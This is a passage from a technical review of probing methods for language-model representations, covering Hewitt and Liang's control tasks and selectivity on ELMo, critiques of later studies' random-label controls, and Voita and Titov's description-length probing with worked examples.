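| MLP, two hidden layers, dropout 0.4 | 97.4 / 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 / 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 / 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 / 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, tuned | 97.2 / 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 / 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, tuned | 97.2 / 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 / 89.8 | 3.0 |

Some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the difference between the printed accuracies, presumably because of rounding. The paper's text gives 16.7 as the default selectivity of the bilinear probe, but its table lists that figure for the probe with dropout. All accuracies are for the development set, which was also used to decide when to stop training, so they may be slightly too high.

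The linear probe and the one-hidden-layer MLP differ by 0.1 percentage points on real parts of speech and by 21.6 on random labels. The MLP predicts the random label correctly for more than nine tokens in ten, so its 97.3 per cent on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe also memorises a good deal. It can reach 71.2 per cent on random labels without learning a label for every word, because a few hundred common words make up more than half of ordinary English text.

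On dependency edges, the one-hidden-layer MLP did slightly better on random attachments than on real ones. This may be because choosing among three fixed rules is easier than finding the parent in a real sentence. Selectivity depends on how hard the control task is, so a selectivity of 6.6 on edges cannot be compared directly with one of 26.0 on parts of speech.

The edge results also show a drawback of always choosing the most selective probe. With default settings, the two-hidden-layer MLP found 93.9 per cent of the real edges and the bilinear probe found 89.0. Tuning reduced the gap to 1.8 points. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo, so a researcher who used only bilinear probes would underestimate what the vectors contain.

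They also compared the part-of-speech errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns before another noun, as in "rental equipment". But they often labelled a singular name ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural name, a mistake the linear probes made less often. The researchers suggest that the MLP detects signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combines them into a label that neither the corpus nor, perhaps, ELMo supports.

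### Rank and hidden size

Hewitt and Liang changed one constraint at a time to see which would lower accuracy on the control task without hurting accuracy on the real one. They limited the rank of the linear probe and the hidden size of the MLPs to 2, 4, 10 or 45 for parts of speech, and to 5, 10, 50 or 100 for dependency edges. For parts of speech, a limit of 10 lowered the linear probe's accuracy by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control. It lowered the one-hidden-layer MLP's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control. For edges, a limit of 50 lowered the two-hidden-layer MLP's accuracy by 1.1 points on the real task and 2.2 on the control.

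Ten intermediate numbers are enough for 45 parts of speech because words with the same label can share a region of the ten-dimensional space. ELMo gives words with similar uses similar vectors, so a few directions separate most of the categories. In the control task, "Monday" and "Tuesday" usually have unrelated labels, so the ten numbers have to preserve the difference between them. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) supports this explanation. It projected representations onto small subspaces and found that linguistic labels remained readable but control labels did not. Accuracy on the part-of-speech control was as low as 68 per cent for one layer of BERT, another language model.

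A small MLP can memorise more than the default linear probe. The caption of Hewitt and Liang's table gives the tuned MLPs ten hidden units, although a sentence in the text suggests 45. With ten units, the one-hidden-layer MLP has less than a quarter as many parameters as the linear probe, and with 45 it has about as many. The MLP scored 80.6 per cent on the control task, while the linear probe scored 71.2. The hidden layer's ability to draw nonlinear boundaries matters more here than the number of parameters.

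### Dropout and weight decay

Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time. The researchers tried rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and found no consistent benefit for MLPs on parts of speech. At 0.4, the MLPs even got better at the control task, by 0.6 points with one hidden layer and 0.9 with two. On dependency edges, a rate of 0.6 made the MLP more selective with two hidden layers but not with one.

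Hewitt and Liang do not explain the failure in detail, but it fits dropout's purpose of improving performance on new data. In a control task, a word keeps the same label in new sentences, so recognising the word more reliably improves control accuracy too. Dropout also leaves an MLP with plenty of capacity. At a rate of 0.4, about 600 of the 1,000 hidden units remain active at each step, and the word's identity is probably spread over many of the 1,024 inputs.

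Dropout did help the linear and bilinear probes. It lowered the control accuracy of the linear probe from 71.2 to 67.3 per cent and that of the bilinear probe from 82.4 to 73.7, while real accuracy hardly changed or rose. A linear probe has no hidden units to fall back on, and dropout on its inputs works much like a ridge penalty. If the surviving inputs are scaled up to keep their average unchanged, then with squared loss a dropout rate of p adds

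p / (1 − p) × Σ wⱼ²hⱼ²

to the average loss on an example. At a rate of 0.4 the factor in front of the sum is 0.67, so the penalty is substantial. With cross-entropy, which these probes used, the relation is only approximate.

Weight decay limits the size of the weights directly. The researchers tried values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. At 0.1, the one-hidden-layer MLP lost 1.8 points of accuracy on real edges and 8.7 on the control, which raised its selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2. This is probably because a probe needs large weights to give very similar vectors unrelated labels, since its output has to change sharply over a short distance. For the bilinear probe, a value of 0.01 raised real accuracy by 2 points and control accuracy by 0.7, so it reduced ordinary overfitting more than memorisation.

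No single setting suited every probe, and Hewitt and Liang warn that good settings for MLPs are hard to find. Linear and bilinear probes were fairly selective without any tuning. Later researchers measured description length partly to avoid choosing such settings by hand.

### Less data and fewer training steps

The researchers also trained probes on 4,000 and on 400 sentences, about 10 per cent and 1 per cent of the data. They expected a probe to need fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise labels. For parts of speech, training on less data raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. The Prague experiment with seen and unseen words also supports this expectation. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* reports that a linear probe on encoder output states reached 92.8 per cent accuracy on unseen words after 500 training sentences and 95.9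 per cent after 30,000. A few hundred sentences contain many examples of each common part of speech, and the rule learned from them also applies to unseen words.

A probe can only guess the control labels of words it did not see in training. Smaller training sets contain fewer word types, which lowers the maximum control accuracy any probe can reach. Some of the gain in selectivity from smaller training sets therefore comes from this lower maximum and would appear even if the probe memorised the label of every word it saw.

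Cutting the training data greatly reduced accuracy on the real dependency-edge task. A sentence has roughly one edge per word, just as it has one part of speech per word, but the bilinear probe for edges has to fit a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear part-of-speech probe. The edge probe also has to learn which pairs of words belong together, and 400 sentences contain few examples of most kinds of pair.

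The early-stopping experiment ended training after a fixed number of steps, between 1,500 and 50,000, instead of at the default limit of 100,000. This had little effect on selectivity for parts of speech. The default limit is about 40 passes through the data, so one pass takes about 2,500 steps, and even the shortest run covers about 24,000 sentences. The most common words appear thousands of times in that many sentences, which is probably enough for the probe to memorise their random labels. Stopping early enough to prevent this would also keep the probe from fully learning the real labels.

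Early stopping did make the MLPs more selective on dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang don't explain why, but the random attachment rules may take longer to learn, because the MLP has to recognise one word's type and also work out whether the other word is that same word, the first word in the sentence or the last. Many real edges follow common patterns, such as a determiner pointing to a nearby noun, and a probe may learn these sooner.

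### Which layer of ELMo represents parts of speech

Several earlier studies had found higher part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and also measured selectivity, using default settings throughout.

| Task and probe | Layer 1: accuracy (%) / selectivity | Layer 2: accuracy (%) / selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 96.6 / 31.4 |
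| Parts of speech, MLP | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.0 / 8.8 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.7 / 6.7 | 84.5 / 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP | 92.5 / −1.0 | 89.5 / 1.4 |

The linear part-of-speech probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 but 5.4 points more selective on layer 2. Layer 1's higher accuracy may mean that it represents parts of speech in a more accessible form, or that it makes the word easier to identify and the probe uses the word's identity as a clue. The control accuracies, 71.2 per cent on layer 1 and 65.2 per cent on layer 2, show that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, but not that the probe relied on it when predicting the real labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* therefore says that the result reopens the question but does not confirm the second explanation.

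The paper describes ELMo's second layer as more selective than the first for all probes on both tasks. But in its table, the bilinear probe on dependency edges is an exception, with the second layer half a point less selective and 5.2 points less accurate than the first. For that probe, selectivity gives no reason to doubt that the first layer is the better source of syntactic information.

Testing the part-of-speech probes on words absent from their training data would help decide between the two interpretations, because a probe cannot have memorised labels for those words. If layer 1 kept its lead on them, memorisation could not explain that lead.

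### Why the random label must belong to the word

Hewitt and Liang contrast their control tasks with earlier experiments in which each example has its own random label. Such labels reveal how much a network can fit in its training data. On held-out data they reveal nothing about capacity. If the experimenter draws the label of each test example uniformly from K possibilities, the label is independent of the vector and of everything in the training set. The probe's expected accuracy is then

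Σ P(the probe predicts label k) × 1/K = 1/K

where the sum runs over all K labels. A probe with a million hidden units and a probe that always gives the same answer both score 1/K on average.

Subtracting such a control score from real accuracy lowers every probe's result by the same amount. On ELMo, the linear probe and the one-hidden-layer MLP would both have scored about 2 per cent on uniform random labels. Both would then have had a "selectivity" of about 95, which would have hidden the difference in memorisation. A held-out control score reflects memorisation only if the random label is attached to something that appears in both training and test data.

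*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows this rule by mapping each distinct word in a part-of-speech dataset to one random label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to properties of word sequences. When a probe predicts how likely a word is after the previous one, the control assigns one random value to each pair of words, or to each triple when the context is two words long.

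Probes can also memorise recurring elements other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that take states from successive positions in a model's written reasoning and predict whether each state will lead the model to the right answer. Since success varies with position, a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so a probe can use only the position's success rate.

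In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used per-word controls on 25 language models, from BERT to models with 8 billion parameters, in six languages. Linear probes were again more selective than MLPs on average, so Hewitt and Liang's result is not limited to ELMo. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. It was close to zero for predicting a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", even where accuracy was above 0.8.

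Selectivity can't separate encoding from memorisation when word identity determines the property being probed. A word's dictionary form depends almost entirely on which word it is, so the real task is close to memorising a list of labels, and a probe should do about equally well on the control task. Li and Subramani take the near-zero selectivity as a sign that the probes used surface correlations, but we should expect that result whether or not the representations encode the dictionary form.

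### Recent "control tasks" with a label for every example

Many other papers cite Hewitt and Liang but assign a random label to each example rather than to each word. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as random labels on inputs and omits the condition that a word always gets the same label. Readers who build controls from that description would get chance accuracy from any probe.

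In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained linear probes on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The probes predicted the answer letter, A to D, for 191 questions. As a control, the researchers gave each question a random letter and repeated the five-fold cross-validation. Each question appears only once, so its random letter is never in the training data when the probe is tested on it. The expected control accuracy is therefore 25 per cent for any probe.

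The control can't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that their results are not an artefact of the probe's capacity. The vectors have 2,048 dimensions and each training fold holds about 153 questions, few enough for a linear probe to fit any set of labels. The control also sets too low a baseline, because 71 of the 191 real answers are A. A probe that always answers A would get 37.2 per cent of the real labels right and about 25 per cent of the random ones, for a "selectivity" of 12 points.

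Their main finding still holds against that better baseline. Probes on the state from which the model produces its answer scored between 48.7 and 69.1 per cent across five versions of the model. Probes on an earlier state, which the model feeds back to itself while reasoning, scored between 32.5 and 41.9 per cent, about the same as always answering A. The held-out accuracies are enough to establish this without the control.

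The control scores in other studies are as uniform as the formula implies. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports probes on a three-way task for 13 language models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels, but stayed between 0.326 and 0.341 for every model with shuffled labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which shuffles labels between whole sequences, average control accuracy was within a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline in all three tasks. The paper calls the comparison selectivity, but any probe would have had about the same control accuracy.

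*Where meaning lives* (2026) also computes selectivity from permuted labels, using 4,000 words and cross-validation. Here each random value belongs to a word, but the folds are also split by word, so no word's value carries over from training to test. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) says only that its control labels were randomly sampled. It infers high selectivity from the lower control accuracy, which was guaranteed if a label was sampled separately for each example.

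A chance result with shuffled labels can still serve as a check on the experiment, because an above-chance score would suggest that copies of the same example were in both the training and test sets, or that the code let test labels influence training. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) permutes labels within each data split and states in advance that held-out performance should remain at chance if arbitrary labels do not generalise.

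In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) trained probes that distinguished vision-language models' states for real images from their states for black ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy. To rule out the possibility that any two sets of inputs are this easy to separate, they split 1,000 states for real images into two random halves and trained a probe to tell them apart. Average accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486 for the three models they tested. But two random halves of one set come from the same distribution, so no probe could have separated them on held-out data. Comparing two kinds of real image, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, would have tested that possibility.

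### Objections to control tasks

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this claim on the language model GPT-2. They compared a linear probe and an MLP with their own method, which puts a sequence of trained vectors in front of the sentence and has GPT-2 predict the label as the next token. They ran all three methods on the trained model and on a copy with randomly reset weights.

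| Method | Parts of speech, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control, reset GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy depends on more than the probe, since it dropped for all three methods between the last two columns. Prompting went from the highest control accuracy of the three to the lowest, close to the 6.6 per cent that a constant guess achieves. Prompting is the worst method by selectivity on the trained model, but it learns least from the reset model.

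The objection is correct, and Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of ELMo's layers depends on it, since the same linear probe memorised less from layer 2 than from layer 1. The representation contains the word identities that a probe needs to memorise the random labels, though not the labels themselves. Selectivity is therefore easiest to interpret when a researcher compares several probes on one representation, as in the main ELMo experiments. When the representations differ, a low control score can mean that the word is hard to identify. Even in the GPT-2 study, the two ordinary probes take different inputs, since the MLP receives a weighted mixture of all layers and the linear probe only the last layer, and this may explain part of the gap between their control scores.

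Control tasks are also hard to define for properties of whole sentences, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a prompt is harmful. Few sentences occur more than once in a dataset, so if each sentence gets a random label, the labels a probe learns in training don't help it on held-out sentences, and its accuracy there will be at chance. A researcher can instead assign random labels to something that recurs, such as a template, a topic or a position, but each choice tests only for memorisation of that element. Li and colleagues studied five tasks, most of which involve phrases or pairs of phrases, but built a control only for parts of speech.

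A further objection, raised in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, is that a control task changes the data by randomising the labels, and neural networks tend to learn simple patterns where they exist. A probe trained on random labels can only memorise them, but the same probe may find a general rule in real labels and memorise little. High control accuracy therefore shows that a probe can memorise, but not how much it memorised on the real task.

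The Prague researchers therefore keep the real labels and compare accuracy on words that were and were not in the training data. Their MLP, with 512 hidden units, was only 1.6 points more accurate on seen words than on unseen ones when trained on encoder output states with the full training set. Hewitt and Liang's MLP, with 1,000 hidden units, could memorise random labels for 92.8 per cent of tokens. The two studies used different models and languages, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a probe with a large capacity to memorise may make little use of that capacity.

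The seen-and-unseen comparison provides almost no evidence about common words, which are the easiest for a probe to memorise and account for much of Hewitt and Liang's accuracy figures. To test these words, a researcher can withhold all training labels for a chosen set of them while leaving the words in the sentences. The Prague researchers credit this approach to Bisazza and Tump but caution that the vectors of neighbouring words may carry information about the unlabelled words.

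## The same ELMo data measured by description length

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, but a researcher still has to search by hand for settings that make the probe selective. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that accounts for the probe's complexity. They tested it with Hewitt and Liang's code and data.

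The score is the description length of the labels, which is the number of bits in an imaginary message. The sender has the representations and their labels, and tries to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the representations. If the representations make the labels easy to predict, the message can be short. Its length includes whatever the receiver needs to obtain the same probe as the sender.

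### From probabilities to bits

Suppose first that both sides already have the trained probe. It gives every possible label a probability, and an ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on a label with probability p. A label with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, one with a probability of 0.99 costs 0.014 bits, and one with a probability of 0.001 costs 10 bits. For n labels the total is

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

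This is the probe's cross-entropy loss, added up over the examples and measured in bits. Rounding adds at most one bit to the whole message.

Without a probe, the sender can treat all K labels as equally likely and encode each one in log₂ K bits, which is 5.49 bits for 45 parts of speech. This "uniform code" is the usual baseline.

If the message length did not count the trained probe, a probe that had memorised every label would reduce it to almost nothing. Voita and Titov therefore include the probe's contribution, which they measure in two ways.

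### The variational code

The obvious method is to send the probe's weights first. Voita and Titov's main probe is Hewitt and Liang's MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which has about 2 million weights. At 32 bits each, they would take 66 million bits, more than 12 times as many as the uniform code uses for all the labels.

The variational code avoids most of this cost by sending each weight only as precisely as the labels require. Sender and receiver agree on a prior, α, which is a probability distribution over the weights before training. Training then produces a second distribution, β, instead of a single value for each weight. The message length is

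L = KL(β ‖ α) + the average of −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) over weights drawn from β

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β has moved from the prior. Suppose the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β is the same as the prior, the weight takes 0 bits to encode. If β has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits, and with a standard deviation of 0.01 it takes 6.6 bits.

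With this prior, the penalty on a weight grows with the square of its mean, as in ridge regression, and the width of the prior takes the place of λ. The researcher no longer tunes λ on a development set but still has to choose the prior. The result depends strongly on this choice, as Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing whole units, so their training also prunes the probe.

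### The online code, worked by hand

The online, or prequential, code doesn't send the probe's weights. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the form of the probe, its random seed and its training procedure, and they divide the data into portions. The sender transmits the labels of the first portion with the uniform code. Both sides then train a probe on those labels, and they get the same probe because the receiver can repeat every training step. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the labels of the second portion. Both sides then train a new probe on the first two portions and use it for the third, and so on.

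Suppose a dataset has 16 binary labels, and each representation is a single feature that alternates between the values A and B, starting with A. If a feature value has appeared m times in training, c of them with label 1, the probe gives label 1 a probability of (c + 1)/(m + 2). The portions end after 2, 4, 8 and 16 labels.

Under the easy rule, A always has label 1 and B always has label 0. After two labels, the probe has been trained on one example of each value, so it assigns the correct label a probability of 2/3, and each label in the next portion takes log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits to encode. After four labels the probability is 3/4, and after eight it is 5/6.

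One example of the random case is the label sequence 1 0, 0 0, 1 1 0 1, 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1, with commas between the portions. After two labels, the probe assigns label 1 a probability of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, so the third label (A, 0) takes 1.585 bits to encode and the fourth (B, 0) takes 0.585. Both B examples have had label 0, so the probe then assigns label 1 a probability of 1/4 for B. The next portion contains two B examples with label 1, which take 2 bits each, and two A examples, which take 1 bit each. After eight labels, A and B have each had equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and every remaining label takes 1 bit.

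| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Easy rule (bits) | Random labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 1.17 | 2.17 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 1.66 | 6.00 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 2.10 | 8.00 |
| Total | | 6.93 | 18.17 |

The uniform code would take 16 bits in both cases. The random labels took more than that because the probe overfitted a coincidence in the first four labels. An overfitted probe generally lengthens the message by making confident mistakes on the next portion of the data, while an underfitted probe lengthens it because its predictions stay uncertain even after training on most of the data.

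### Results on parts of speech

For ELMo, Voita and Titov split the 950,028 training labels into 11 portions. The first contains 0.1 per cent of the labels, and each later portion roughly doubles the number sent so far. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, which computes a word's vector from its spelling alone. The accuracies were measured on the test set, so they differ slightly from Hewitt and Liang's development-set figures.

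| Layer | Accuracy: real / control (%) | Variational code: real / control (kilobits) | Online code: real / control (kilobits) | Online compression: real / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 | 29.5 / 16.9 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 | 53.1 / 9.9 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 | 44.3 / 7.1 |

Compression is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the message. The uniform code takes 950,028 × log₂ 45, or about 5,217,000 bits. This formula reproduces the published ratios only if a kilobit is 1,024 bits, which makes the uniform code about 5,095 kilobits. Dividing by a message length of 96 kilobits gives a compression of 53.

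At layer 1, the real and control accuracies are only 5.6 points apart, but the online code for the control task is more than five times as long as the code for the real task. Part of this contrast comes from comparing accuracies rather than error rates. The probe mislabels 2.5 per cent of words on the real task and 8.1 per cent on the control, so its error rate more than triples.

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, yet the random labels need a longer message. Voita and Titov conclude that description length is correct here and accuracy is not. But the accuracies make sense, because layer 0 identifies the word, which is all the probe needs to predict a random label, and contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. The random labels need a longer message because the probe has to learn a separate label for every word.

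Any code for a control task has a minimum length, however good the probe. The receiver starts with no information about the random labels, so the message must in effect contain a label for every distinct word. With 40,000 distinct words and 4 bits per label, for example, the labels would take about 156 kilobits. Description length can therefore distinguish the two tasks partly because of how Hewitt and Liang built the control.

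For the real task, both codes are shorter on layer 1 than on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang's question about whether layer 1 only makes words easier to identify remains open, because the control message is also shorter on layer 1. Knowing the word is clearly not enough for the best result, since layer 0 has the shortest control message of the three layers but the longest real-task message. Easier identification could still explain some of the 19-kilobit difference between layers 1 and 2.

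### How much of the message pays for the probe

The variational code separates the bits needed to describe the probe from the bits needed to describe the labels using that probe. In Voita and Titov's results, the control probe takes several times as many bits to describe as the real one. It also keeps more units after pruning.

| Layer | Real task: inputs, first hidden, second hidden | Control task: inputs, first hidden, second hidden |
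|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1,024, 1,000, 1,000 | 1,024, 1,000, 1,000 |
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

On layer 1, the pruned probe for real parts of speech has about 40,000 weights, slightly fewer than a linear probe on all 1,024 inputs. The pruned control probe has about 307,000. The training procedure produced a small MLP that kept its accuracy, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to compare a range of hidden sizes to find one.

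For the online code, Voita and Titov calculate the probe's description length by subtracting the loss of the final probe, trained on all the data, from the total message length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area under the learning curve and above the final loss. In the toy example, the probe trained on all 16 labels of the easy rule gives each correct label a probability of 9/10, so the labels would take 2.43 of the 6.93 bits, leaving 4.50 for the probe. On ELMo, the probe's description length calculated this way is again much longer for the control task.

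Every bit of an online message encodes a label, so counting part of the message as the probe's description length needs a justification. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that under certain conditions the average difference is at least the description length of the trained weights. Their proof does not cover models that underfit, or models that memorise so strongly that the weights almost determine the training labels. Of the 99 image classifiers they trained on a dataset with 100 classes, three that severely underfitted had a negative difference, which cannot be a description length. A probe that has memorised most of a control task's labels may also fall outside the proof, so the split is least justified for the task where Voita and Titov found the largest probe description length.

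The final loss can also come from held-out data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the test loss in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, which studies fine-tuning a language model's own weights. The choice matters when each example has its own random label. A model that memorises all the labels has a training loss near zero, so subtracting the training loss would assign almost the whole message to the model. Subtracting the test loss gives a result close to zero, because the model has learned nothing that applies to new examples.

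### Ten probe settings and five random seeds

Voita and Titov claim that measuring description length doesn't require a search for probe settings. To support this, they repeated the experiment with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units each. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the ten settings.

| Layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Online code, real (kilobits) | Online code, control (kilobits) |
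|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5–93.7 | 92.7–97.2 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 97.0–97.3 | 75.0–89.4 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

On layer 0, control accuracy was higher than real accuracy in eight of the ten settings and lower in the two with 50 units, but the control message was longer than the real one in all ten. This is the main evidence for the claim, although the minimum length of a control message contributes to the difference in length.

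Description length is less stable on the control task. On layer 1, the longest description of the control labels is 66 per cent longer than the shortest, because small probes underfit the random labels. Accuracy on the real task, however, hardly depends on the setting and, like description length, ranks layer 1 above layer 2 in all ten cases.

The variation across random seeds is better evidence against accuracy as a measure. Voita and Titov trained the main probe with five seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48 per cent on layer 1 and 97.31 on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38 on layer 1 and 97.48 on layer 2, which reverses the ranking. The description lengths of the two layers stayed well apart for all five seeds. When accuracy is close to 100 per cent, small differences depend on a few borderline words, whereas the length of the online code also reflects how quickly the probe learned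 and how confident it was.

### ELMo with random upper layers

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained embeddings at layer 0 but had random matrices in place of the weights above it. They used seven tasks and a different probe, which reads one or two marked spans of a sentence. The table gives results for layer 1 of each model and for layer 0, which the models share.

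| Task | Accuracy: trained / random (%) | Online code: trained / random (kilobits) | Online code, layer 0 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 462 |
| Phrase types | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 175 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 | 40 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 60 |
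| Relations between nouns | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 15.9 |

The random copy needs a longer message on every task. For parts of speech, its message is 53 per cent longer, although its accuracy is only 2.1 points lower. But its error rate is almost double, at 4.3 per cent compared with 2.2 per cent, so a researcher comparing error rates would also have noticed the difference.

The two codes sometimes rank the layers differently. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code is longer on the trained layer 2 than on the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but the online code is shorter (55 against 65). Voita and Titov write that the trained layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task, but their online code is slightly shorter on layer 2 for named entities and for relations.

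### Choices that remain in the online code

The ten settings vary only the size and depth of an MLP. Voita and Titov kept the same optimiser and learning rate throughout and did not test a linear probe, although Hewitt and Liang had found linear probes the most selective. A linear probe that misses some of the information would give a long code for every portion of the data. The ranking of two layers could also differ from the MLP's if one of them stores the property nonlinearly.

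Portion sizes also affect the total. With the easy rule in the toy example, sending the labels one at a time takes 6.34 bits, and sending them in two portions of eight takes 10.10. On ELMo, the first 0.1 per cent of the labels takes about 5 kilobits under the uniform code. A first portion of 1 per cent would take 51 kilobits, more than half of the 96 kilobits that the whole message takes on layer 1. Researchers can compare description lengths only if they have used the same portions.

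The description length also depends on the order of the data. If all eight A examples come before the B examples, the easy rule takes 11.88 bits instead of 6.93, because the probe has seen no B example before the last portion. Donoway and colleagues note that shuffling leaves the expected length unchanged but adds variance. They advise using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders.

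The experimenter must still choose how to regularise the probe, since the first one has about 2 million weights and is trained on only 950 labels. If it overfits, it assigns high probability to wrong labels, and the following portions take more bits to encode. Voita and Titov limit this by early stopping on a development set of 40,117 labels, apparently at every portion. A receiver would need those development labels to repeat the training, but the message does not include them. Sending them with the uniform code would add another 215 kilobits.

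Their experiments therefore support only the claim that, on this dataset of 950,028 labels, the size of the MLP does not change which layer has the shortest message or which of the two tasks has the longer one. They do not show that the number of kilobits depends on the representation alone, or that a researcher with a few hundred labels can skip tuning the settings.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Several later studies adopted the online code because they regarded it as less dependent on the probe. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it on the grounds that traditional probing results depend heavily on hyperparameters. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to the sound features of letters in models that inflect words, partly so that results can be compared across models and properties.

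The study of sound features divides the uniform code by the message length, as Voita and Titov do, so a higher score means a better representation. The study of gender uses the inverse ratio, so a lower score is better. ELMo's layer 1 scores 53 under the first definition and 0.019 under the second.

Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, did tune their probes. They studied Chronos-Bolt, a model that forecasts time series, and trained linear probes to tell whether a sine wave's frequency was above or below a threshold. They ran 100 trials to find the learning rate, weight decay, dropout and other settings that gave the shortest message. This search is legitimate in principle, because the sender could include the chosen settings in the message, adding perhaps 10 bits for each. But the result is the minimum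 over many probes, so comparing it with an untuned probe's result would be unfair.

Their score is the space saving, 1 − (message length / uniform code). It was close to 1 in all four blocks of the model's decoder and lower at the output layer. With random labels it was zero or negative, which they take as confirmation that their probes are selective. If the random labels are uniform and drawn separately for each example, however, every probe has this result on average. When a probe gives the K labels probabilities p₁ to p_K, the expected cost of a random label is

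(1/K) × Σ −log₂ pₖ ≥ log₂ K

The two sides are equal only when all the probabilities are equal. A probe that gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 uses 1.74 bits on average, while the uniform code uses 1. A negative saving therefore indicates how overconfident the probe was, which accuracy on such labels would not show, but it gives no information about selectivity.

Sun and colleagues apply the online code to explanations that score how much each input word contributed to a language model's answer. Their probe, a two-layer MLP, receives the five highest scores and predicts whether the model answered from the supplied text or from memory. They first train the probe on 10 per cent of the data, then update it after every 10 examples instead of retraining it from scratch on each portion. They repeat this for 10 random orderings of the data and report the average number of bits per label,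 which reduces the effect of any one order.

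## The case for the most accurate probe: grammar in eleven languages

Control tasks and description length both penalise probes for memorisation. By contrast, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers who want to know how much information a representation carries about a property should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. They applied this approach to multilingual BERT, a single language model for many languages, using grammatical labels in eleven of them.

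### Entropy, mutual information and the bound

The entropy of a label T, in bits, is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

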